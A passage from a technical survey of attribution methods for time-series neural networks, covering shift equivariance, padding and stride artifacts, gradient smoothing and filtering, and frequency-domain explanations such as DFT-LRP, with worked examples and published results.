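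Each recording in this experiment holds one heartbeat, so the experiment tests only whether maps move with the signal. Repetition over several beats is inferred through step 4. A uniform map and a copy of the input signal both score a perfect 1, though neither gives any information about the network. The score also depends on whether the map's values are signed. If a map proportional to 1 + cos(2ωn) stayed in place while its signal moved, it would still score 2/3, because the positive mean always matches. Without the mean, it would score 0. Scores for signed maps and for maps of magnitudes are therefore hard to compare.

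It matters just as much whether the comparison shifts the map back to align with the original. *CoLaX* (2026), a method for explaining time series classifiers, shifted signals by 1 to 5 samples and found an average rank correlation of 0.96 between the maps, but an overlap of only 0.72 between their highest-scoring points. The paper suggests that the salient patterns may have changed position. If they moved with the signal, as they should in an equivariant map, a comparison at fixed positions would count that movement as an error.

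### Padding and the edges of the recording

Real recordings do not wrap around, and many networks pad them with zeros. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) notes that convolution and pooling at every position are equivariant only if we ignore edge effects. Because of these effects, convolutional layers can exploit absolute spatial location, as the subtitle of *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) states.

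The peak detector shows what happens to the map. Start the heartbeat recording at a peak and keep two cycles, and put zeros beyond both ends:

| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| IG, circular padding | 8, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1 | 8, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| IG, zero padding | 8, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1 | 8, −1, 0, 0, 0, 2 |

The last sample is the rising flank of a beat that the window cuts off. With a zero on either side, it forms a small peak, and its score changes from −1 to 2.

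In a shallow network, zero padding disrupts the repetition only near the edges. If the electrocardiogram network used zero padding, only the first and last six scores could break the repetition, because its three layers have filters three samples wide. In a deep network, the effect can reach across the whole recording. Circular padding doesn't solve the problem for a recording that ends partway through a cycle, because joining its ends creates one cycle of the wrong length.

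### A stride of 8 and a period of 10

Many networks shorten the signal as they process it by moving a filter or pooling window several samples at a time. This step size is called the stride. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, describes the result as periodic shift invariance, which holds only for shifts by multiples of some number. In the image network Zhang analyzed, this number doubled with every layer that halved the resolution.

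Three such layers give a total stride of 8. With circular padding, a final average over time and a recording length that is a multiple of 40, the network's output stays the same when the input shifts by a multiple of 8 samples. An 800-hertz tone sampled 8,000 times per second has a period of 10 samples, so the tone stays the same when it shifts by a multiple of 10. The proof requires a shift that is a multiple of both, and the smallest is 40 samples, or four cycles. It therefore guarantees only that the map repeats every four cycles. Those four cycles start at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 relative to the network's grid of eight samples, so the network may process each one differently. The 200- and 250-hertz tones do not have this problem because their periods, 40 and 32 samples, are multiples of 8.

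Identical cycles can receive different scores when a network has a stride of 2 and the signal has a period of 3. Suppose the signal is 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, and the network adds up the larger value from each successive pair. The pairs are (3, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 2), so the output is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. IG gives the first cycle the scores 3, 0, 0 and the second 3, 0, 2. The scores differ because the value 2 contributes only when it is paired with the 1.

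A stride can also change the output itself. In Zhang's example, this kind of pooling turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but it turns the same signal shifted by one sample into 1, 1, 1, 1. A network that averages the result would give 0.5 for the original signal and 1 for the shifted one. If the network takes the maximum at every position and smooths the result before dropping every second value, the average is 0.75 both times.

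### Networks that are only nearly invariant

Some networks flatten their features before the final layers, giving each time position its own weights instead of averaging over time. This design doesn't enforce shift invariance, but training on randomly shifted copies of the data can teach it approximately. A nearly invariant network might then have nearly equivariant maps.

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a flattened electrocardiogram network on shifted heartbeats. Its predictions became almost invariant, but the equivariance of its attribution maps dropped considerably. Similarly, image networks with a strong built-in tendency towards invariance under rotation and reflection kept almost invariant outputs during training, while their gradients lost equivariance. IG still had an average equivariance score of 0.87 on one of these networks, tested on images from another dataset.

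A small change in a function can come with a large change in its derivative. Adding 0.01 sin(100xₙ) to a network's output changes the output by at most 0.01, but can change its derivative with respect to xₙ by as much as 1. Training on shifted copies pushes the network toward equal outputs for a realistic recording and its shifts. Each entry of the gradient measures the response to changing a single sample, which usually produces a recording unlike any in the training data. This mismatch probably explains much of the result.

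The electrocardiogram comparison has a confound, however. The paper describes the flattened network as the original with its final average replaced, but the architecture it lists also has three pooling layers that each halve the signal, for a total stride of 8. Flattening may therefore not be the only reason for the drop.

Many trained networks are not even close to invariant. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) concludes that most modern convolutional networks are neither invariant by design nor perfectly equivariant. Demirel and Holz (2025), in *Shifting the Paradigm*, measured how often networks gave the same prediction for two random cyclic shifts of one recording:

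| Task | Same prediction after shifting |
|---|---|
| Heart disease from electrocardiograms, two datasets | 98.5% and 98.4% |
| Sleep stages from brain recordings | 95.1% |
| Step counting from wrist movement | 54.3% |
| Heart rate from optical pulse sensors, two datasets | 62.0% and 32.1% |

In heart-rate estimation, shifts of only 10 to 100 milliseconds could change the estimate by more than 80 beats per minute. Training on shifted copies raised the lowest consistency figure only from 32.1% to 52.8%. These numbers probably overstate the problem a little, because any change of class counts as a disagreement, and Demirel and Holz found that consistency fell as the number of classes grew. A cyclic shift also moves the join between the end and the start of the recording into the middle, where it can look like a sudden jump. Still, a network whose estimate changes by 80 beats per minute isn't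 simply measuring the spacing of the pulses, so a map that doesn't repeat may accurately describe that network.

Even for single heartbeats, position in the window can affect a network's accuracy. *Importance attribution in neural networks by means of persistence landscapes* (2023) placed 187-sample beats at random positions in a window twice as long, and accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.8%.

### Signals whose period varies

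Heartbeats are not exactly evenly spaced, and the pitch of a voice drifts. Such signals have no P with Tᴾx = x, so the fourth step of the proof does not apply. If the network is invariant to shifts, the map should still shift with the whole recording. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) distinguishes shifts from uniform scaling, which stretches the whole recording, and from nonlinear warping, which stretches some parts more than others. A network that is invariant to shifts need not be invariant to scaling or warping.

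Scores sometimes repeat in a weaker, local sense. In a network like the one for electrocardiograms, two beats with the same shape and the same close surroundings get the same scores even if the intervals between beats vary. *TimeSliver* generalizes this into a requirement that identical segments of a recording receive identical scores. Its proof relies on segment features that do not depend on position. On some datasets, including the brain recordings used for sleep staging, the model adds a positional encoding, which gives the network each segment's position, so the proof no longer holds.

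The requirement is also probably not always desirable. A network that detects premature beats may need to compare the interval before a beat with the interval after it. It could then be right for two beats with identical shapes to get different scores because one came early.

### Averaging over shifts

We can make any attribution method equivariant by averaging. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that the average of e(Tᵏx) over all shifts is the same for a signal and its shifted copies. That is the right property for a list of influential training examples, which should not change when the signal moves. A map, however, should move. Applied to the heartbeat train, this average would turn the scores 0, −1, 8, −1, 0, 0 into 1 at every sample. For maps, we have to shift each result back before averaging:

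ē(x) = (1/N) Σₖ T⁻ᵏ e(Tᵏx)

If x moves by j samples, the sum contains the same maps in a different order, each shifted back by j fewer samples. The averaged map therefore also moves by j samples, for any network. In the stride-2 example, shifting the signal by one sample and shifting the map back gives 3, 0, 2 for the first cycle and 3, 0, 0 for the second. Averaging this map with the original gives 3, 0, 1 for both cycles.

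The amount of computation depends on the network. Covering every shift of a one-second recording with 8,000 samples takes 8,000 maps, or 400,000 gradient computations if IG uses 50 steps per map. If the network has circular padding, a final average over time and a total stride of 8, eight shifts and 400 gradient computations are enough, because shifting by another 8 samples only moves the map. For other networks, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest sampling shifts at random and adding more until the explanation is stable enough. They tested this on explanations in terms of medical concepts, not on maps.

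The more serious objection is that averaging describes a different network. With a constant baseline, the averaged IG map is exactly the IG map of

f̄(x) = (1/N) Σₖ f(Tᵏx)

which is the original network's output averaged over all shifts. For the fixed template, f̄ is zero for every signal, since the positive and negative responses cancel. The averaged map is therefore zero at every sample, while the actual output swings between −NA/2 and NA/2 as the tone moves. The repair removes all trace of the template's dependence on phase.

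A repair that only makes the map repeat is even less informative. Shifting an exactly periodic signal by whole periods leaves it unchanged, so averaging over those shifts is the same as averaging the cycles of a single map. This takes almost no computation and makes any map repeat, even one made of random numbers.

Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend enforcing invariance only when the network itself is invariant, and they prefer methods that need no averaging. IG with a constant baseline is already equivariant for such a network, so averaging is useful mainly for methods with random baselines. Averaging is also appropriate when the deployed system averages its own predictions over the same shifts, because f̄ is then the network in use.

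Later work has taken both sides of this argument. *DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers, averages over small transformations of the image to suppress the parts of a map that do not move consistently with it. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) objects that making explanations respect symmetry can reduce their inconsistency but leaves the network relying on the same evidence as before. It instead uses attribution equivariance as a training signal, so that the network changes too. If retraining is not an option, we can report the averaged map together with the range of the output across the shifts. For the template, that range would show that the output depends on phase, which the averaged map hides.

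## Irregularity added by gradients, pooling and strides

An attribution map can repeat exactly, with the same period as its signal, and still contain fast variation that the signal lacks. In convolutional networks, much of this variation comes from the layers that downsample the signal. Their strides can break the repetition, as described in the last section, but they also add a pattern to the gradient, which carries over to gradient-based attribution maps.

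### Max pooling and average pooling

Suppose a pooling layer reduces each successive pair in a series of eight samples, which rise and fall once, to one number. Max pooling keeps the larger value and average pooling takes the mean. If the output is the sum of the four results, each pair receives a gradient of 1 in the backward pass. Max pooling passes all of it to the larger sample, because a small change to the other one doesn't affect the output, while average pooling gives half to each.

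| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1, 3 | 5, 6 | 5, 4 | 2, 0 |
| Gradient, max pooling | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient, average pooling | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| IG, max pooling | 0, 3 | 0, 6 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| IG, average pooling | 0.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 3 | 2.5, 2 | 1, 0 |

The signal changes slowly, but the max-pooling gradient switches between 0 and 1 at almost every sample. If we feed the 200-hertz tone into the same layer, the gradient repeats every 40 samples, as it should. But its strongest oscillation is at 3,800 hertz, where the tone has no energy, and is nearly 13 times as strong as the gradient's component at 200 hertz.

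This pattern is partly correct, since a 5 next to a 6 adds nothing to the sum. But IG overstates the 6's contribution. Setting the 6 to zero lowers the output by only 1, because the 5 takes its place. As in the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), IG gives one sample all the credit, whereas Shapley values divide it, giving 2.5 to the 5 and 3.5 to the 6.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes a softer rule that divides the gradient within a pool in proportion to the activations. Activations of 5 and 6 would get 5/11 and 6/11 of the gradient. The map becomes smoother, but its values are no longer derivatives of the network.

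### Strides and uneven overlap

A convolution with a stride can produce a similar pattern without selecting a maximum. Suppose a filter covers three samples and moves two at a time. Away from the edges, every second sample falls under two filter positions and the others under one. If all three weights are 1 and the network adds up the filter's outputs, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1, whatever the signal. With weights a, b and c, half the samples get a + c and the other half get b, so the gradient is uniform only if a + c = b.

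*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces the checkerboards in computer-generated pictures to this uneven overlap. Many image generators enlarge a picture with a transposed convolution, which is the same operation as the backward pass through an ordinary convolution. In two dimensions, the factor of two becomes a factor of four. A network could learn balanced weights, but Odena and colleagues report that networks struggle to do so.

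If the filter length is a multiple of the stride, the same number of filter positions cover each sample, but the weights applied to each sample can still differ. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give the example of a 2 × 2 filter with a stride of 2, three weights of 1 and one of −1. Its gradient on a blank image is a regular grid of positive and negative values. In one dimension, the filter (1, −1) with a stride of 2 has the gradient 1, −1, 1, −1 on every signal, so the signs alternate even when the input does not oscillate. The extreme case is a filter of length 1 with a stride of 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that such a layer uses only a quarter of an image's pixels, and the rest get no gradient from it.

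These patterns look like fine texture on a photograph, but on a signal they look like tones. Three convolutions with a stride of 2 produce a gradient pattern that repeats every 8 samples, which at 8,000 samples per second means oscillations at multiples of 1,000 hertz. The fifth harmonic of a 200-hertz voice and the fourth of a 250-hertz voice are also at 1,000 hertz, so a reader could easily mistake the artifact for evidence about pitch. However, the voice's harmonics move when its pitch changes, while the artifact stays at 1,000 hertz.

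### Measurements on image networks

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues measured how much of this irregularity reaches the attribution maps of trained networks. They computed the two-dimensional DFT of the maps for 1,000 photographs and averaged the amplitudes over all images and directions. They call the resulting curve of amplitude against frequency a Fourier signature. Gradient-based methods had more power at high frequencies than methods such as occlusion, which only use the output's response to altered inputs.

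They then followed the gradient back from the output of ResNet50, a common image network. Its high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling layer and stayed fairly stable between them. An untrained copy with random weights showed a similar trend, so the pattern does not depend on what the network has learned. Gradients had much less high-frequency power in a version with average pooling.

Muzellec and colleagues warn that spectral slopes are not comparable between blocks because the image size changes, so some of the jump may come from the change in resolution. The comparison also does not isolate max pooling, because the average-pooling version replaced the strided convolutions too. A test on another network, VGG16, comes closer to isolating it. Max-pooling windows that moved one pixel at a time added less high-frequency content than windows with a stride of 2, while increasing the stride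 from 2 to 4 made little difference.

The eight samples behave the same way. Moving the max-pooling window one sample at a time changes the gradient from 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0. A sample that is not the maximum in one window can now be the maximum in the next, so most of the switching between 0 and 1 disappears.

All of these measurements come from photographs, and there seems to be no comparable test on the maps of networks for sound, heart or vibration signals. The nearest evidence comes from generated audio, where *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) shows that transposed convolutions are prone to adding tonal artifacts. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) describes these artifacts as periodic noise that listeners hear as buzzing. Gradients pass backwards through the same operation, so similar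 tones are likely in attribution maps, but nobody seems to have measured their strength in a trained signal network.

### FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues propose removing the artifacts with a low-pass filter, a method called FORGrad. It computes the DFT of the gradient, deletes everything above a cutoff frequency, applies the inverse transform and passes the result to the attribution method. The cutoff depends on the network and the attribution method. To choose it, they try many values on 1,280 images and keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. They then report results on 1,280 other images.

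The score is the difference between the results of two tests. The insertion test restores pixels to a blank image, highest-ranked first, and averages the class probability as it does so. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, so a good map should give a low average. The table shows the scores before and after filtering for ResNet50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and ViT (a vision transformer). SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and SquareGrad averages their squares.

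| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

The filter substantially improves the scores of signed methods on ResNet50 and takes almost no time to run. The best method without gradients scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while a filtered gradient took less than one second. In a control with random maps, smooth blobs scored −0.018 and scattered points scored 0.041, which suggests that smoothness alone does not raise the score.

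The improvement is less consistent than the paper's summary implies. IG got worse on ConvNeXt, and its gain on ResNet50 nearly vanished when the tests replaced pixels with random noise instead of zeros (0.06 to 0.07). Muzellec and colleagues say the benefit is smaller on ViT because it has no pooling or strides. *DAVE* reports grid-like artifacts in such networks too and traces them to attention and to the step that cuts the image into patches, so the two papers disagree about how free of artifacts these gradients are.

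### Whether the fast variation is noise

Muzellec and colleagues consider the gradient's high frequencies uninformative. In their experiments, a gradient with those frequencies filtered out predicted the network's response to small changes in the image almost as well as the full gradient did. But a pattern that comes from the architecture can still describe the network correctly. If a stride gives the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1, then raising a sample with a score of 2 moves the output twice as much as raising a sample with a score of 1 by the same small amount.

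Herdt and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They tried three ways to remove the checkerboard from maps computed at hidden layers:

- Averaging the gradient at each strided convolution with copies shifted by one pixel. The deletion score became 16.2% worse.
- Running the convolution itself on shifted copies and averaging the results. The deletion score became 44.2% worse, and the accuracy of one network, ResNet34, fell from 73.3% to 53.3%.
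- Training replacement layers that shrink the image smoothly. ResNet34's accuracy hardly changed (73.1%), but the deletion score was still 11.8% worse on average over the networks tested.

Insertion scores improved slightly with the first and third repairs. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network probably relies on some pixels more than others, so deleting those pixels degrades its output more. The replacement layers use the pixels more evenly, so the resulting map is smoother but describes a slightly different network.

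Smoothing an attribution map can remove real information. Averaging the map 2, 1, 2, 1 with a copy shifted by one sample gives 1.5 everywhere, which is easier to read. The same operation turns the map 1, −1, 1, −1 into zero everywhere, even though the network being explained in that case responds only to differences between neighbouring samples.

### Variation with a sample's value

Gradients can amplify irregularity even without pooling or strides. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyse how the output changes with the value of a single input, and treat that curve as a sum of slow and fast oscillations. Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of each oscillation by its frequency, so the term 0.01 sin 100x from the last section becomes as large as the slow term in the gradient of sin x + 0.01 sin 100x.

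Averaging over perturbed inputs has the opposite effect. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to x multiplies the derivative of an oscillation sin κx by exp(−σ²κ²/2). With σ = 0.03, the slow term above keeps more than 99.9% of its size and the fast one about 1%. This is why SmoothGrad produces smoother maps. As Sarpong and Commey note, the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, but it usually lacks completeness.

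The two effects together favour oscillations with κ near 1/σ, so the noise level determines which variation dominates the map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the usual noise level as 5% to 20% of the input's range, with about 50 noisy copies, so the user's choice of σ can vary by a factor of four. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, for the version with squared gradients, changing the noise level can reverse the ranking of two pixels.

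These frequencies describe variation with a pixel's value, which is not directly related to variation across the image or along time. For example, the energy detector is a quadratic function of each sample, so its output varies slowly with the sample's value, but its gradient oscillates along time as fast as the tone does. Conversely, if a network sums 0.01 sin 100xₙ over all samples, its output varies quickly with each sample's value, but its gradient on a constant recording is the same at every time point.

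Mehrpanah and colleagues observe that, for images, the two kinds of variation tend to occur together. A later paper, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), derives a link between them for data in which neighbouring inputs are highly correlated. The result may not carry over to signals with strong high frequencies, because successive samples have a correlation of 0.99 for a 200-hertz tone but −0.99 for a 3,800-hertz one.

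The earlier paper also proves that the sign of the average gradient in IG can depend on the perturbation level, here the distance the path runs from the input towards the baseline. Suppose f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. For the input 2, the average slope is −1 if the path stops halfway to zero and +0.5 if it goes all the way. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour conclude that a negative gradient need not mean a negative contribution. That is right for the gradient alone, but each sign in this example is correct relative to the point where its path ends. If IG always runs to a stated baseline, the ambiguity is the familiar problem of choosing that baseline.

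### What the remedies do to an oscillation

The noise that SmoothGrad adds to the input has no effect on the alternation in the simplest detectors. The energy detector's gradient is linear in the samples, so the noise averages out and leaves the original gradient, with half its values negative. The 2, 1, 2, 1 pattern of the strided filter also remains, since it does not depend on the input. The noise does help with max pooling: for the 200-hertz tone and noise equal to 10% of its range, the larger sample of a pair gets at most 71% of the gradient instead of all of it. SmoothGrad may therefore reduce the irregularity from pooling while leaving the oscillation that follows the signal. But its noise is independent at each sample, and Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour list time series among the data for which independent noise is a poor choice.

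Low-pass filtering is riskier. In one of the examples from Muzellec and colleagues, the best cutoff was 10 cycles per image, which would be 10 hertz for a one-second recording. Any cutoff below 200 hertz removes the energy detector's entire gradient for the 200-hertz tone, so the IG map would be zero everywhere even though the network detects the tone perfectly. A cutoff just below 1,000 hertz would remove the stride artifact described above, but also any real response to a voice's higher harmonics.

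Filtering the finished map may be better, although on images it worked less well than filtering the gradient (0.26 against 0.31 for IG on ResNet50). For the energy detector, the IG map consists of a constant and an oscillation at 400 hertz. Removing the oscillation leaves NA²/4 at every sample, which is positive and still sums to the output. Any filter that preserves the map's mean also preserves its total. If the filter averages over only a few cycles, the filtered map can still show which part of a recording supports the class, but no longer which samples within a cycle.

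Squaring avoids cancellation between positive and negative gradients and often scores well on images. On a vision transformer, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour found that it raised the insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375 for SmoothGrad and from 0.227 to 0.401 for IG without the multiplication by the input. But squaring hides which class the evidence supports, just as taking absolute values does. For the two-tone classifier, the squared gradients are 16, 32, 16, 32, 144, 32, 16, 32. Samples 0 and 2 both get 16, although IG scores them 3 and −1. Reversing the subtraction to explain the other class leaves the squared map unchanged.

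Another option is to smooth the network itself. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a rounded version, (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows. This also softens the abrupt on–off gating that added harmonics to the gradient of the hand-built 1- and 4-hertz classifier. They measured the average spatial frequency of each map and used how far a method shifted it from the raw gradient's average as a proxy for lost faithfulness.

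| Network and map | Average frequency (scaled) | Change from raw gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Rounded ReLU (β = 0.9), raw gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Rounded ReLU (β = 0.9), SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The rounded network's raw gradient is smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, without any post-processing. However, the comparison used networks trained only until they reached 60% validation accuracy. When Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained them fully, the smoother networks were less accurate than the ReLU network. The proxy is also a weak test for signals because it ignores position. Shifting a map by half a period does not change the score, even if every peak in the map then lies over a trough in the signal.

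## Moving the explanation from time to frequency

Filtering and smoothing change the scores in a time map, but each sample still gets one score. We can instead keep the network and its gradients unchanged and score something other than samples. For the two-tone classifier, whose time map is 3, 2, −1, 2 repeated once, the natural choice is to score the two tones.

### An inverse transform in front of the network

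Let T be an invertible transform such as the DFT, and let z = T(x) be the transformed signal. The inverse recovers the samples, so

f(x) = f(T⁻¹(z)) = g(z)

The function g is the original network f with one extra layer in front, which rebuilds the samples from the frequencies. It gives the same outputs as f and needs no training. Any attribution method that works on f also works on g, but on g it scores frequencies instead of samples.

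Vielhaben and colleagues call the extra layer a virtual inspection layer and combine it mainly with LRP. Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that the same layer works with any existing attribution method and any one-to-one transform, and they try it with nine methods. One of their transforms replaces each sample with its difference from the previous one, so a flat stretch of an electrocardiogram becomes a run of zeros, which matches the usual zero baseline. *CENDRe* (2026), a method for extracting concepts from time series networks, inserts a Fourier transform in the same way to find the frequencies at which each concept appears.

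For a linear transform, the time map and the frequency map add up the same products in two ways. The time score of a sample is xₙcₙ, where cₙ is the gradient (for gradient times input) or the average gradient (for IG from zero). The inverse transform expresses xₙ as a sum of components, and we can multiply each component by cₙ separately. The table shows these products for the two-tone classifier, with tones of amplitude 1 and 0.5.

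| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient c | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | −2.83 | −6 | −2.83 | 2 | 2.83 | |
| First tone × c | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Second tone × c | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Time map | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 12 |

Adding down the columns gives the time map. Adding along the rows gives 16 for the first tone, which raised the output, and −4 for the second, which lowered it. The magnitudes of these sums are the two energies that the classifier compares.

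Taking the DFT of the finished time map does not give this result. The DFT of the sequence 3, 2, −1, 2, 3, 2, −1, 2 is nonzero only at k = 0, 2, 4 and 6, so it misses k = 1, the frequency that determined the output. Rezaei and colleagues make the same point about a network trained on signals with a short distinctive shape and a dominant frequency. The time map highlights the shape, and transforming that map would not reveal the frequency.

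Rezaei and Liu also split signals into components, such as a trend and a seasonal cycle, that add up to the original. They warn that backpropagation spreads attribution similarly across the components, because every term of a sum has the same gradient. They therefore multiply each component's scores by the drop in confidence when that component is missing. The warning clearly applies to raw gradients, but IG and gradient times input already multiply the gradient by each component's value, as in the table. Multiplying by a further factor would break completeness.

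### Deriving DFT-LRP

LRP passes relevance back one layer at a time, so it needs only one more step to reach the frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues call the result DFT-LRP. The derivation starts from an existing time map Rₙ.

1. For a real signal, the inverse DFT is xₙ = (1/√N) Σₖ [Re(yₖ) cos(2πkn/N) − Im(yₖ) sin(2πkn/N)]. This is a linear layer whose inputs are the real and imaginary parts of all the yₖ.
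2. The real part of yₖ feeds (1/√N) Re(yₖ) cos(2πkn/N) into sample n. The imaginary part feeds in −(1/√N) Im(yₖ) sin(2πkn/N).
3. LRP divides Rₙ in proportion to these inflows. They add up to xₙ, so each input receives its inflow times Rₙ/xₙ. We then sum what it receives over all samples.
4. The real and imaginary parts of one frequency each have a score, and we add the two. Writing yₖ as a strength rₖ and a phase φₖ, with Re(yₖ) = rₖ cos φₖ and Im(yₖ) = rₖ sin φₖ, the cosines and sines combine into a single cosine.

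Rₖ = (rₖ/√N) Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ) Rₙ/xₙ

The total stays the same. If we add up all the Rₖ, the terms multiplying each Rₙ/xₙ sum to xₙ, which leaves the sum of the Rₙ.

In the two-tone example, the ratio Rₙ/xₙ is the average gradient in the table. Both phases are zero, and r₁ is √2. The sum over samples is 16, so R₁ = (√2/√8) × 16 = 8. The mirror image at k = 7 also gets 8, and k = 2 and k = 6 get −2 each. The four scores add up to 12.

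The final formula that Vielhaben and colleagues print has −φₖ where this one has +φₖ, and it lacks the factor 1/√N. Neither difference fits their own definition of the DFT, and their separate formulas for the real and imaginary parts lead to the plus sign. Without the factor, the scores in the example would add up to 34 instead of 12.

The wrong sign has no effect in the example because the phases are zero. If the signal arrives one sample later, the scores should still be 8, 8, −2 and −2, because the classifier ignores phase, and with the plus sign they are. With the minus sign, even after restoring the missing factor, they become 0 at k = 1 and 7 and +2 at k = 2 and 6, so the decision appears to come from the tone that counted against it.

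The sign error is probably only in the printed formula. In the paper's tests on signals with random phases, DFT-LRP performed the same as IG and gradient times input computed through an inverse DFT layer, which would not have happened with the wrong sign. Kechris and colleagues later rederived the formula with the plus sign, but their final version also omits 1/√N and has an extra factor of 2. Implementers can catch all three errors by checking, on a delayed signal, that the frequency scores add up to the same total as the time scores.

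Delaying the signal changes how each score divides between the real and imaginary parts. The score of 8 at k = 1 belongs entirely to the real part before the delay and splits into 4 and 4 afterwards. This split depends on where the recording starts, which is a good reason to report only the sum.

A shorter way to write the same result is

Rₖ = Re(yₖ Cₖ*)

where C is the DFT of the average gradient and the star means that the sign of its imaginary part changes. A frequency therefore gets a score only if it is present in both the signal and the gradient. This removes some of the irregularity that pooling adds. When a 200-hertz tone passes through the max-pooling layer described earlier, the strongest oscillation in the gradient is at 3,800 hertz. The tone has no energy there, so the frequency map gives it a score of zero. A stride artifact at 1,000 hertz can still get through if a voice has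 a harmonic at that frequency.

### Tests on artificial tones

Vielhaben and colleagues first tested the method on signals whose important frequencies they had chosen. Each signal had 2,560 samples and mixed several sine waves with random phases, all completing fewer than 60 cycles per recording. A network with two hidden layers identified, with over 99% accuracy, which of four target frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per recording) were present.

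They then measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the right frequencies. It was 0.94 with weak noise in the signals and 0.80 with strong noise, but the gap disappeared when they ignored everything above 60 cycles, where the signals contained only noise. The raw gradient, which is not multiplied by the signal, reached only 0.51 with weak noise and 0.46 with strong noise.

This is a fairly easy test. LRP, IG and gradient times input gave the same results, which Vielhaben and colleagues attribute to the network being only slightly nonlinear. The test shows that the transform step works, but not how the methods would compare on a deep network.

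It also cannot show how the network uses missing frequencies. To label a signal as containing 5 and 16 cycles but not 32 or 53, the network has to detect that the last two are absent. An absent frequency has yₖ = 0, so its score is zero however much the decision depends on its absence. A time map has the same problem at samples where the signal crosses zero, so changing coordinates moves the problem from samples to frequencies.

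### Spoken digits and an added-noise shortcut

The next tests used AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits from 60 speakers. Vielhaben and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to tell male from female voices, one using the raw waveform and the other using the strength of each frequency. They averaged DFT-LRP maps over 3,000 recordings and listed the frequency bands in the top tenth of relevance.

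| | Waveform network | Frequency network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 98% |
| Male voices | 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz | 83–160 Hz, plus a few frequencies around 300, 340 and 430 Hz |
| Female voices | 182–255 and 392–487 Hz | 157–253 and 18–20 Hz |

The first band in each cell is close to the usual range of the fundamental. The waveform network also relies on harmonics, while the frequency network relies mostly on the fundamental and, for women, on some low-frequency noise. The waveform network's time maps showed none of this.

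Some of the match with human voices would appear for almost any network, because each score contains the factor rₖ and voices are loud at their fundamental and harmonics. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the two networks' relevance scores had an average correlation of only 0.43 for the same recordings.

To create a known shortcut, Vielhaben and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which only the spoken zeros contained pink noise, a hiss with most of its energy at low frequencies. The network learned the shortcut and classified 98% of recordings with added noise as zero, whatever the digit. It was about 94% accurate on its own data, no different from a network trained on clean recordings, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the shortcut.

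In the frequency map, the shortcut network's relevance was concentrated between 0 and 50 hertz, while the regular network used the fundamental and harmonics of the voice. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that such a shortcut can only be detected in frequency. But in their time maps, only the shortcut network gave relevance to the beginning and end of the recording, where nobody is speaking. A careful reader could have suspected a problem from the time map, but would have needed the frequency map to identify the noise.

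An explanation that is easier to read is not necessarily more faithful to the model. In the paper's test on the ordinary digit classifier, features were added to an empty signal in order of relevance while the probability of the correct digit was tracked. With LRP, time points did better than frequencies (0.73 against 0.66). With IG, frequencies did much better (0.60 against 0.34). When features were deleted instead, LRP scored 0.28 in both domains. The paper cautions against comparing domains this way, because setting a frequency to zero and setting a sample to zero create different kinds of unnatural input.

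### Integrated Gradients over complex coordinates

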